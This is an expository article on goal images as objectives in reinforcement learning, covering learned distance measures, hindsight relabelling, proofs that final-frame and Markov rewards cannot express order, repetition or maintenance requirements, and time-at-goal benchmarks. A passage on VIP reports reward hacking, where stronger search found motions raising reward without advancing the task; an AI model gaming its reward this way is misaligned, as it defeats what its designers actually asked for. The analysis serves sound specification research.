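# Goals That Are Processes: What a Target Image Cannot Specify, and the Alternatives

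## How a goal image serves as an objective

A goal image is a picture of a desired scene that a person gives a robot or other learning agent as its objective. For example, a photograph of a kitchen with the cup in the drying rack and the drawer shut can replace the instruction to put the cup away and close the drawer. The agent compares its camera view with the photograph and acts to make them match. This method suits tasks whose aim is to produce a particular scene. Other tasks are processes, such as rinsing a cup three times or carrying a full one without tilting it. For these, researchers have tried other forms of instruction, including sequences of pictures, video demonstrations and temporal logic formulas. The single picture predates most of these alternatives and is the simplest to analyze.

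### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of this work uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, a robot arm beside a kitchen sink might have a cup, a tap and a drawer within reach, with a camera filming them from the side. The arm and its control program are the agent. The state is the full condition of the scene at one moment, including the position, tilt and speed of the cup, the water in it, the flow from the tap, the opening of the drawer and the angle of every joint in the arm. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent through its sensors, here a camera frame and perhaps the joint angles. A full cup and an empty one can give the same observation because the inside of the cup is hidden from the camera.

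An action is one command to the motors, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The agent issues one action at every time step. A trajectory is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one attempt, which most papers call an "episode". A policy is the rule that selects the actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it selects action a in state s.

The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. For the drawer, an engineer might pay 1 if it is shut and 0 otherwise. This is a Markov reward, one that depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, with no reference to earlier history. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, define as the discounted sum of future rewards:

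R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the present return, so a policy that shuts the drawer sooner scores higher.

### From a reward to a picture

An ordinary policy serves one task. To cover many tasks with one policy, researchers add the goal g as a second input, which gives a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), with a goal-conditioned reward, r(s, a, g). The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. A photograph supplies the description, but someone still has to build the function that compares the current scene with the photograph, and much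 of the early research on goal images went into that.

The strictest comparison is an exact match. Andrychowicz and colleagues let every goal correspond to a predicate, a statement that is true or false of each state, and give the agent a reward of −1 at every step where the predicate is false. Their simulated arm worked from the coordinates of the objects rather than from images, and a puck counted as delivered once it lay within a fixed tolerance of the target. Exact matching is impractical with camera frames, since a moving shadow or a little sensor noise is enough to break the match. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a graded score. Its agent receives a reward only for its last action, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the final state is to the goal.

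Systems of this kind commonly use the camera frame as the state. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong et al., 2018) acknowledges that this is a simplification, which assumes the current frame contains everything relevant to what happens next.

### Measuring the distance between two pictures

The easiest graded score to compute is pixel distance, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in two images. It works badly because an object's size in the frame has little to do with its importance for the task. The arm covers a large part of the picture and the cup a small part, so a frame with the arm in the right pose and the cup in the wrong place can score better than the reverse. In *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) plotted the pixel error for a pushing task against the object's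 position. The error was low near the goal but had a false minimum elsewhere, which they attributed to occlusion. They then gave a real arm goal images of an open or a closed drawer. A planner that used pixel error opened the drawer in five of ten trials and closed it in none of ten. Their own system, which used a learned distance, opened it in eight and closed it in seven. Closing was harder for the pixel-error planner because the arm could match its pose in the goal image and leave the drawer open. Ten trials are few, and the two planners differed in more than the distance, but zero successes in ten is hard to attribute to chance.

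Nair and colleagues had already replaced the pixels with a learned representation. Their system, RIG, first gathers frames with a simple exploratory policy and trains a variational autoencoder on them. This is a pair of neural networks: an encoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the list. Two frames that show the cup in nearly the same place tend to get similar lists. If e(s) is the encoder's output for the frame s, the reward is

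r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖,

the negative of the straight-line distance between the two lists. The autoencoder has a further use. The program can draw new lists from it at random and treat each as a goal, so the agent practises on goals of its own with nobody there to supply pictures or scores. On a real arm that had to push a puck, RIG left the puck 4.5 cm from its target on average over 15 attempts, against 14.9 cm for a baseline with pixel distance. In simulation Nair and colleagues also changed the reward alone and kept the rest of RIG as it was, and learning was again faster with the learned distance than with pixels.

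An autoencoder still encodes appearance, and Warde-Farley and colleagues doubted that visual similarity would be enough in complex scenes, where objects vary in appearance and much of the image is irrelevant to the goal. They trained the reward through a matching task. The policy receives a goal frame and acts for a fixed number of steps. A second network receives only the last frame of the attempt and has to pick out the goal frame from a set of decoys. Features the agent cannot control don't help the second network find the match, so the representation comes to reflect the things the agent can control.

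Tian and colleagues measured distance in time steps. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the attempt, and 0 before that. The best possible return from a point d steps away is then γᵈ, so a network that has learned to predict this return also gives the distance, d = log_γ(return). In the earlier example, a predicted return of 0.35 means the goal is ten steps away. Simulated pushing tasks allowed a cleaner comparison than the drawer task because only the distance measure changed. In those tasks, the step count outperformed distance in an autoencoder's representation every time.

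Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, took the step count from videos of people. Their method, VIP, treats the last frame of any clip as the goal of that clip, and it trains an encoder φ so that the distance to the last frame shrinks smoothly as the clip runs. The training set was a large collection of first-person footage of everyday activity, with no robots in it. For a robot task the user supplies a goal image g, and the reward at each step is the drop in distance:

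r = ‖φ(o_t) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o_{t+1}) − φ(g)‖,

where o_t is the observation at step t. Added up over an attempt without discounting, these rewards cancel in pairs and leave the distance at the first frame minus the distance at the last.

Ma and colleagues trained a policy for a real arm on about 20 demonstrations per task, using this reward to weight the more useful moments more heavily. The policy closed a drawer in ten of ten trials, compared with five for plain imitation using the same encoder, and folded a towel in nine, compared with two. In a simulated kitchen, a search program guided only by this reward solved about 30 per cent of the tasks, and 44 per cent with a larger search budget. With several rival encoders, results worsened as the budget grew. Ma and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the stronger search found motions that raised the reward without advancing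 the task.

### Relabelling failures as successes

Even with a good distance measure, the arm hardly ever shuts the drawer early in training, and if it is rewarded only for success, it learns nothing from nearly every attempt. Andrychowicz and colleagues found a way to use these failures. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net but would have scored had the net been further right.

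In the kitchen, suppose the agent is given a picture of the closed drawer as its goal, but it misses the handle and pushes the cup to the edge of the counter. The algorithm stores every step of the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the final scene, cup at the edge, as the goal. Under the second goal the attempt is a success, and the agent learns from it how to move a cup to the edge of a counter. This substitution is valid because the goal influences which actions the agent selects but not how the world responds to them. It requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

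Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a puzzle with n switches, in which each action flips one switch and the goal is a particular pattern. Relabelling raised the largest puzzle that a standard algorithm could solve from n = 13 to n = 50.

The new goal can be any later frame, not just the final one. *GCHR* (2025), a more recent method that builds on relabelling, defines the goals available at step t as everything the agent achieved from t to the end of the attempt. The first action of a 50-frame attempt can therefore be used to train the agent to reach any of the frames that followed. RIG takes half of its substitute goals from invented scenes. Tian and colleagues, who trained on a fixed set of recordings, found that a network trained only on goals the agent reached underestimates the distance to goals it cannot reach. To correct this, they mixed in frames from other recordings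 in which the arm was in a similar pose but the objects were probably somewhere else.

### Imitation with a goal image

Relabelling also makes it possible to train a policy without a reward. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning labels each recorded trajectory with its own last frame as the goal, then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions from the current observation and that goal. Tian and colleagues used this method as a baseline, and it was one of their strongest on the harder pushing tasks.

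*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023) applied it on a much larger scale, with 36 real robots and 134 real objects. RoboCat is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it controls several kinds of robot arm. The goal image for any episode, successful or not, can be the episode's own last frame. For a successful episode, it can also be the last frame of another successful episode of the same task. With this second option, the robot doesn't have to reproduce the exact state in the image, which Bousmalis and colleagues describe as an example of the solved task. If the task is to put an apple into a bowl, the image may show the bowl in another spot, and the robot still succeeds as long as the apple ends up inside.

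They trained reward models to sort successful episodes from failures. A reward model is a learned model that scores an agent's behaviour against a stated task. Theirs gave a yes or no for each frame and were trained on episodes in which people had marked the moment of success.

### What made the method attractive, and what it takes for granted

Goal images were appealing largely because nobody had to write a cost function. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a brick-stacking project whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms that had to be weighted carefully. With VIP, the user supplies a picture instead. Self-supervised practice was also quick, with RIG learning to reach visual targets on a real arm in about an hour of interaction. A picture doesn't require a vocabulary or a list of objects either, since an image has the same number of pixels whether the counter holds one cup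 or five. Nair and colleagues trained a policy with two pucks on the table, and it could handle one or none.

Goal images are still in use in 2026. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) generates them from the current camera view and a written instruction, and *Flow as Flow* (2026) proposes photographing a tidy room so that a robot can later restore it. Describing goals in words has meanwhile become a practical alternative. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and outputs text or scores. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions.

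Relabelling with reached frames assumes that for any state one can easily find a goal which that state satisfies. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who state this requirement, consider it not very restrictive. Goal images meet it automatically, because every frame satisfies the goal of looking like that frame. But the frame counts as a success however the agent reached it, so every relabelled example teaches the agent only to arrive at a given scene. Bousmalis and colleagues make this restriction explicit for RoboCat. They define a task by its valid start and end states, judge an episode by whether its last state is a valid end state, and admit only tasks whose success can be judged from the end state alone.

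## What the last frame leaves out

Bousmalis and colleagues limited RoboCat to tasks whose success can be judged from the end state. That restriction excludes many ordinary instructions. For example, a photograph of a cup on a table doesn't show whether the robot kept the cup level on the way there. A sharper camera or a better distance measure wouldn't help, because the objective specifies only the end state.

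### The same-last-frame argument

Write a trajectory as τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, o_T), where o_T is the last observation, and let g be the goal image. The argument has three premises:

1. The score is S(τ) = f(o_T, g). The function f may be pixel distance, a learned distance or the verdict of a large model, as long as it receives no other part of the trajectory.
2. A function returns the same output whenever it receives the same inputs. If τ and τ′ end on the same observation, then S(τ) = S(τ′).
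3. An objective expresses a preference for τ over τ′ only by giving τ the higher score.

A final-observation objective therefore gives the same score to any two trajectories that end on the same observation. A policy's expected score is the average of f over the last observations it produces, so two policies with the same distribution of last observations also have the same expected score, however differently they behave before the end.

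The converse also holds. Suppose a person's ideal score U is the same for any two trajectories with the same last observation. For each possible image o, let f(o) be the score U gives every trajectory that ends on o. Then U(τ) = f(o_T) for every τ. Final images can therefore convey an objective exactly when it depends on the last observation alone. "Final images" here means a score for every possible picture or, for a task with only success and failure, the full set of acceptable pictures. One photograph with a fixed distance measure conveys less.

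Rewarding the agent at every step doesn't necessarily help. VIP, the step-by-step reward from Ma and colleagues, has an undiscounted total that depends only on the first and last frames, so attempts that share those frames receive the same total. A bonus for finishing early would distinguish a short attempt from a long one, but not two attempts of equal length.

### Five ways to deliver half a cup of water

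Suppose a robot has to bring water in a clean, opaque cup. In the intended attempt it runs the tap over the outside of the cup once, fills the cup halfway, carries it slowly and level to a mat, wipes it dry and lets go. Four other attempts each differ in one respect:

- In the tilted attempt, the robot tips the cup by 30 degrees on the way. The cup is only half full, so nothing spills.
- In the hurried attempt, it swings the cup across in a third of the time, stops hard and waits for the water to settle.
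- In the filled-first attempt, it fills the cup and only then rinses the outside.
- In the twice-rinsed attempt, it rinses the outside two times before filling.

All five attempts last one minute and end on the same frame, a dry cup on a mat, so any objective that depends only on the final observation gives them the same score.

The tilted attempt breaks a maintenance goal, which requires a condition to stay true over a period. If p is a predicate such as "the cup is within ten degrees of vertical", then p(s_t) must be true at every step t of the period.

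The hurried attempt differs in its manner of execution, which covers path, speed, force, contact and style. Some requirements on manner become maintenance goals, conditions that must stay true throughout, once a sensor measures the right quantity. A speed limit, for example, becomes "the cup is moving slower than 20 centimetres a second". Other requirements, such as "approach the cup from the same side each time", compare one part of the attempt with another, so a condition on a single moment cannot express them.

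An order requirement constrains when events happen relative to each other. Here the rinse must come before the fill (t_rinse < t_fill), so the filled-first attempt violates it. A repetition requirement sets an exact, minimum, or maximum number of times an event occurs. Here the rinse must occur exactly once (N_rinse = 1).

Test cases for order are easy to get wrong, because reordering the steps can also change the ending. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) collects videos of tasks that a judge can't score from the final state alone. One pair of videos shows the same three actions in different orders. In the first, a person puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up. In the second, the person picks the fork up from the sink, puts it back and then turns on the water. A final picture would separate these two videos, since the fork ends up in the person's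 hand in the first and in the sink in the second. It fails only when the reordered steps lead to the same scene, as with the rinsing and the filling.

### A ladder of expressiveness

The obvious remedy is to score more than the last frame. The table lists four ways to compute a score, from narrowest to widest, and the kinds of requirement each can express. It omits cases where the process leaves a visible mark on the final scene.

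| Score computed from | Maintenance | Manner | Order | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame | No | No | No | No |
| Sum over single frames | Yes, if a frame shows the condition | Pose and path | No | Time spent, but not the number of repeats |
| Markov reward on the true state | Yes | Speed and force as well | Only if the earlier step has changed the state | More or fewer, but no exact number |
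| History-dependent reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A sum over single frames has the form Σ r(o_t), with an optional extra term for the last frame. It can easily penalise the tilted attempt. If the designer deducts 1 for every frame in which the cup leans more than ten degrees, only an attempt without any such frame keeps a total of 0. Speed is harder to score, because a frame of the cup halfway across looks much the same at any speed. The designer could favour a longer carry by rewarding each frame in which the cup is in the air, but the robot could earn that reward by holding the cup still and then rushing.

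Adding up the rewards for each frame loses the order of events. Shuffling the frames before the last one leaves the sum unchanged, and since the cup is opaque, the intended and filled-first attempts can consist of the same frames in a different order. Discounting can reliably distinguish the two orders only if each event happens once. In that case, with a reward of +1 for a rinse at step i and −1 for filling at step j, the total γⁱ − γʲ is positive exactly when the rinse came first. With γ = 0.9, a robot that rinses at step 1 and fills at step 2 scores 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. But a robot that wrongly fills first, at step 1, and then rinses at steps 2 and 3 scores −0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 0.64.

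Single frames also don't show how many times something happened. Six frames of a finger on a button may come from one long press or two short ones. A Markov reward on the true state removes this ambiguity because it can be given for the transition from "button up" to "button down". It can also depend on velocity, force and the water inside the cup. The designer can deduct 1 whenever the robot rinses a cup that already contains water, which penalises the filled-first attempt. This works because filling changes the state and the change is still there when the rinse begins. If the rule were to ring a doorbell before opening the door, and ringing changed nothing in the state, the reward for opening the door couldn't depend on whether the robot had rung.

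A fixed reward for each press cannot specify an exact number of presses. If each press earns c, then n presses earn c·n. Three presses earn more than two only if c is positive, but then four earn more than three. Specifying an exact number requires a state that already contains a count.

A history-dependent reward can use everything up to the present step. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives a stricter example, in which serving food counts only if the agent washed its hands beforehand and did nothing to dirty them in between. Such a reward can be any function of the trajectory, so it covers all four kinds of requirement. But nobody can write it down as a table, because the number of possible histories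 is infinite, so *Rewarding Behaviors* describes the rewarded histories in a temporal logic that refers to the past.

They also show that the ladder doesn't always match intuition about which tasks are simple. Giving a reward r in every state where a goal G holds is a Markov reward, and it favours an agent that keeps G true. Giving the reward only the first time G becomes true requires a record of whether G has been true before, even though the task sounds simpler.

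The ladder includes only part of a larger and less orderly family. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Many pairs are incomparable. For example, linear temporal logic and reward machines (finite-state machines that track progress and give reward accordingly) can each express a task that the other can't. A few formalisms can express everything below them, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise these formalisms in general.

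### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Most reinforcement learning relies on Markov rewards, so their limits matter in practice. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. The environment has finitely many states, which Alice can't alter. For each type of task, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can convey.

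Their proof needs only two states and two actions. In kitchen terms, a robot first rinses a cup and then fills it, and each time it can use the left tap or the right tap. The task is to use a different tap for each step. The acceptable trajectories have the returns

r(rinse, left) + γ·r(fill, right) and r(rinse, right) + γ·r(fill, left),

and the unacceptable ones have the returns

r(rinse, left) + γ·r(fill, left) and r(rinse, right) + γ·r(fill, right).

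Both pairs contain the same four terms, so they have the same sum, and the acceptable returns can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones. Filling at the right tap would have to earn more when the robot has rinsed at the left tap, but a Markov reward can't depend on the earlier choice. Abel and colleagues add that no change to the discount factor or to how actions lead from state to state would let a Markov reward express this task.

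Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Any of the four directions will do, and the state consists of the robot's coordinates. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) return to this task and prove a general result that explains it. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains every policy that takes only permitted actions, and no others.

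One half of the proof constructs a reward function that gives a reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. The other half relies on all optimal policies sharing the same action values, meaning the best return available after each action in each state. The best actions in one square therefore don't depend on what the robot does in the others. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions in every square, so a robot that switches between them is also optimal.

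A weaker requirement, that each acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one without the acceptable ones having to tie, admits some additional tasks but still excludes the grid task. Suppose "always left" is acceptable and scores below the optimum. By a standard theorem on policy improvement, which Abel and colleagues use in another of their proofs, the robot can then change its action in a single square and do at least as well. The new policy breaks the rule, because it goes left everywhere except in that square, but it scores no lower than "always left."

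A Markov reward can easily express "always go left". Skalse and Abate note that such a reward can single out any deterministic policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. Difficulty arises when a task accepts several policies but rejects mixtures of them. Instructions about how to do something often have this form, as when a person doesn't mind which hand a robot uses as long as it doesn't switch.

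These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. For each set, they ran an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies aren't a sample of what people want from robots, so the percentages are weak evidence about practical tasks.

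*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) describes training a point to travel between opposite corners of a square, with the far corner as its goal. The point had to pass through the top-left corner on the way from bottom left to top right, and through the bottom-right corner on the way back. Heading for the goal was therefore correct after the detour and wrong before it. The paper describes this as a rule that a per-step reward can't express, which is true as long as the state contains only the point's position. If two permitted routes cross, they can exchange the parts after the crossing, and one of the resulting routes may skip the required corner. Without discounting, the two new routes together have the same total return as the two old ones. A reward that scored all permitted routes equally would then have to give the shortcut the same score.

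Zhang and colleagues' learner imitates its own past attempts, relabelled as if the places it reached had been its goals. They enforced the rule by checking recorded attempts. The program discards relabelled stretches that skip the required corner and treats a complete attempt that breaks the rule as a negative example. After 150,000 training attempts, this learner followed the rule more reliably than two reward-based methods, for which the rule was a penalty on every step of an offending attempt. Zhang and colleagues had to penalise the relabelled copies too, because otherwise a forbidden shortcut would have counted as a success at reaching its own endpoint. The goal was the far corner throughout, so the rule affected the agent only through the selection and scoring of its training data.

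Some requirements can't be checked even from the full history of what an agent did, because they depend on what it could have done. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. They prove that an ordinary reward can rank policies correctly in any one known environment, but that no single reward does so in every environment unless the requirement doesn't really depend on what is possible.

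### When the process leaves a mark

The same-last-frame argument applies only to trajectories that end on the same frame, and real processes often leave visible marks. If a robot is told never to open a jar, an intact seal in the final picture is good evidence that it obeyed. Freight companies put indicators on crates that change colour when someone tips the crate too far. With one of these on the cup, the tilted attempt would be visible in the final photograph. A final image is enough whenever no trajectory that breaks the requirement can end on the same frame as one that meets it, because the objective then depends only on the last observation among the trajectories that can actually happen.

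Most marks are less reliable than a seal. If the robot didn't dry the cup, drops on the outside would show that water had touched it, but not how many times or whether this happened before the filling. The drops might also come from a splash. This ambiguity matters more for training than for inspection, since an agent rewarded for a wet cup will learn the easiest way to wet it. Other marks fade before the last frame or never show up in a picture. Wybitul and colleagues collected videos of a person heating a banana and of a person putting one in a microwave without switching it on, and a warm banana looks the same as a cold one.

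Skalse and Abate discuss an extreme case while examining whether a Markov reward can make an agent risk-averse. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the final state identifies the whole history and a Markov reward can assign any score to that history. They don't consider this much of a solution, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the same reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different one. Goal images that depend on marks have a similar weakness. A picture of an intact seal is useful only if every way of opening the jar breaks the seal, and that may not be true of another jar.

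### Adding the history to the state

An engineer might object that the reward depends on history only because the state was badly chosen. If the reward depends on an earlier event, one can record that event and add the record to the state. For the button, the record is a counter n with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3". The reward is +1 for the press that takes n from 2 to 3 and −1 for the press after that. Without discounting, exactly three presses earn a total of 1 and any other number earns 0. This reward is Markov on the enlarged state (s, n).

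The method is general, and the main difficulty is keeping the record small. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) estimates that, with |S| states and |A| actions, storing full histories of length H can expand the state space to the order of (|S| + |A|)ᴴ. For ten states, four actions and twenty steps, that is roughly 8 × 10²² states, whereas the button counter turns ten states into fifty.

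Much of the research therefore looks for compact records of the history. An algorithm by Bacchus and colleagues labels each state with only the part of the history that affects the reward. *HIRL* (2016) covers tasks with k sequential subgoals, where the reward for one subgoal depends on having reached the one before, and it compresses the history into k bits, one per subgoal. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* uses the state of a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur, as the record, and its algorithms let the agent learn which record it needs. The general question is still open. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) looks for the coarsest addition to the physical state that still allows history-dependent preferences to be evaluated step by step.

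Enlarging the state answers the objection that rewards can't depend on the past, but it doesn't make a goal image sufficient. The final enlarged state (s, 3) records that the robot pressed the button three times, while a photograph of the scene shows only s. The counter is a number in the robot's memory, so the photograph is the same whether the count is 2 or 3. The person has to supply "n = 3" alongside the picture, as a number or a rule, and the objective is then no longer just an image. If the counter appears on a display in view of the camera, the photograph does include it, but then the display is a mark on the scene, like the broken seal.

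If each goal paired an image with a count, relabelling would still work, because every attempt reaches some frame with some count. But someone would have to decide in advance to count presses, which a plain goal image doesn't require. The policy would also need the count, or some other form of memory, to stop at the right time.

### Hidden state and hidden history

Two attempts can also share a last frame because something blocks the camera's view. If a kettle stands between the camera and the cup, the final pictures may match even though the cup is upright in one case and on its side in the other. In the tilted attempt, by contrast, the final state is the same as in the intended one, down to the water level, and only the past differs. A judge with perfect knowledge of the present scene would know whether the cup behind the kettle was upright, but not whether the robot had tilted it on the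 way.

The opaque cup can produce either problem. If the robot had tipped a full cup over the sink, some water would have run out, and the lower water level would be a hidden part of the final state. An overhead camera or a scale under the mat would reveal it. With the half-full cup, nothing spills, and no instrument that starts measuring after the robot lets go can detect the tilt.

Memory serves a different purpose in each problem. When part of the state is hidden, earlier observations help the agent infer the present state. The standard tool for this is the belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the classical result that the agent can do as well with the belief state as with the full history, and adds the example of a cart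 that balances a pole but senses only velocities. If the starting positions are known and the sensors are free of noise, the agent can add up the velocities to recover the positions exactly, and then it no longer needs the earlier readings. The classical result assumes that the reward depends only on the present state and action. When the task is to rinse exactly once, the reward also depends on the past, so the agent must keep its record of the rinses even if it knows the present state perfectly.

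Nair and colleagues acknowledged assuming that the current frame contains everything relevant to what happens next. Even if that assumption holds, the frame is enough only to predict the future, and the score may still depend on the past. Bacchus and colleagues build their method on this distinction. In their problems, the effects of actions depend only on the current state, and only the reward depends on history.

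## Keeping a condition true instead of reaching it once

Some requirements that extend over time need no record of the past. The agent can meet them by bringing about a scene and then holding it. Suppose a robot receives a photograph of a kitchen door standing open. The door has a spring and swings shut unless the gripper holds it. The photograph fits three different instructions:

- Reach: the door has to be open at some moment, so the robot may push it open and let go.
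- End: the door has to be open when the attempt ends, whatever happened earlier.
- Stay: the robot has to open the door and hold it open from then on.

Let G be the set of observations that count as matching the photograph. Reaching means that o_t is in G for some step t, and ending there means that the last observation, o_T, is in G. Staying means that every observation from some step onwards is in G. If the attempt has a fixed last step, a robot that opens the door at that step also counts as staying. Researchers therefore count the steps spent in G, require a minimum stay, or treat the attempt as having no end.

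Published evaluations differ on whether an agent must be near the goal at the end of an episode or only at some point during it. *GaussFly* (2026), on visual navigation, includes a measure called "oracle success", which counts an episode as a success if the agent came within half a metre of the goal at any time step. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) counts an episode as a success only if the agent is within a metre of the target object when the episode ends. An agent that passed close to the target and kept going would succeed under the first rule and fail under the second.

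### How the reward decides

Two policies for the door show what separates the readings. Policy A opens the door at step 5 and lets go at once. Policy B approaches more carefully, opens it at step 8 and holds it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and steps counted from 0, their returns under three reward rules are:

| Reward rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the first match, which ends the attempt | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 |
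| 1 at step 20, the last step, if the scene matches then | 0 | 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 |
| 1 at every matching step, with no end | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 0.9⁸/(1 − 0.9) = 4.30 |

Every row uses the same photograph and the same test for a match. Only the timing of the reward and the rule for ending the attempt differ, and these differences reverse the ranking. If every matching step earns 1 but the attempt stops at step 8, A still scores higher, at 0.59 to B's 0.43. Allowing one more step raises B's score to 0.82, which is enough to put it ahead.

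Andrychowicz and colleagues' reward of −1 for every step without a match gives the same rankings. If the attempt ends at the first match, A scores −4.10 and B scores −5.70. If it continues forever, B's score stays the same, but A's falls to −9.41 because it now includes the penalties after the door swings shut.

Ending the attempt when the agent reaches the goal treats the goal as "absorbing", meaning that an agent that gets there stays there. Tian and colleagues' step-count distance relies on this rule. The assumption is reasonable for a drawer, which stays shut when the robot lets go, but wrong for the door.

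### Setpoints

Process control, the branch of engineering concerned with running plants such as chemical works, treats staying as the normal case. Engineers give each important quantity, such as the temperature of a reactor, a target value called a setpoint. The controller has to bring the quantity to that value and keep it there. In the formulation that Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, the controller incurs a cost at every step, which may include the setpoint error. For a temperature x_t and a setpoint x*, the total could be

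Σ (x_t − x*)².

Reaching the setpoint brings the cost to zero for that step only. Disturbances, such as a change in the incoming material, can push the temperature away again, so the controller has to keep correcting it. Most plants use a PID controller, which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

The other readings also occur in this field. In a batch process, such as making one lot of a drug, the main objective is usually a quantity measured at the end, like yield or quality. Bloor and colleagues illustrate reinforcement learning with a robot that must reach one cell of a grid at the lowest cost. In each case the target is a point in the state space, and the cost function determines what the controller should do about it.

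### Objectives that reward staying

A goal-conditioned policy can learn the stay reading too. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

r_g(s_t, a_t) = (1 − γ)·p(s_{t+1} = g | s_t, a_t),

the probability that the next state is the goal, scaled by 1 − γ. (For continuous states it is a probability density.) The agent receives this reward at every step and arrival doesn't end the attempt. The best policy therefore goes to the goal and stays there.

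They prove that the expected return equals the probability of finding the agent at the goal at a random future moment. Moment t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so nearer moments are more likely than distant ones. In the door example, this probability is 0.06 for policy A and 0.43 for policy B, because the random moment falls at step 8 or later with probability 0.9⁸.

Their algorithm never computes the reward. It takes a state and an action from a recording and draws a later state from the same recording, with a random delay that follows the distribution above. It then trains a classifier to distinguish this later state from one drawn at random from all the recordings. The best possible classifier outputs

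log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ],

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent at g at the random later moment, given that it took action a in state s. The denominator doesn't depend on the action, so the policy can simply choose the action with the highest output. If the robot lingers in a scene, the recording contains many frames of it and the random draw selects them more often. This is how time spent at a goal enters the objective.

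The method works with images, as in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023), a study of robotic goal reaching in which the state and the goal are both camera images. A goal image can thus serve as an instruction to hold a scene if the training objective rewards holding it. *PRTS* (2026) uses the same equality between return and probability.

### Measuring time at the goal

A benchmark that records only whether an agent reached the goal can't show whether it learned to stay there. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) introduced JaxGCRL, a set of eight simulated tasks with two measures. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal region at least once, and "time near goal" is how long it stayed close. In the paper's comparison of training losses for the contrastive method, the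 DPO loss had one of the highest success rates, but its policies tended to leave the goal sooner.

The gap can be much larger. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) trained simulated robots to minimise the time to first arrival, then let the episodes run for 1,000 steps. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha et al., 2026) compared collecting practice data with and without intermediate waypoints. The table gives some of the results.

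| Task and training | Reached the goal at least once | Steps at the goal, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze, first arrival only | 100% | Over 800 |
| Humanoid, first arrival only | 100% | Negligible |
| Arm pushing a cube, first arrival only | About 90% | Near zero |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, with waypoints | 47.7% | 281 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, without waypoints | 69.0% | 247 |

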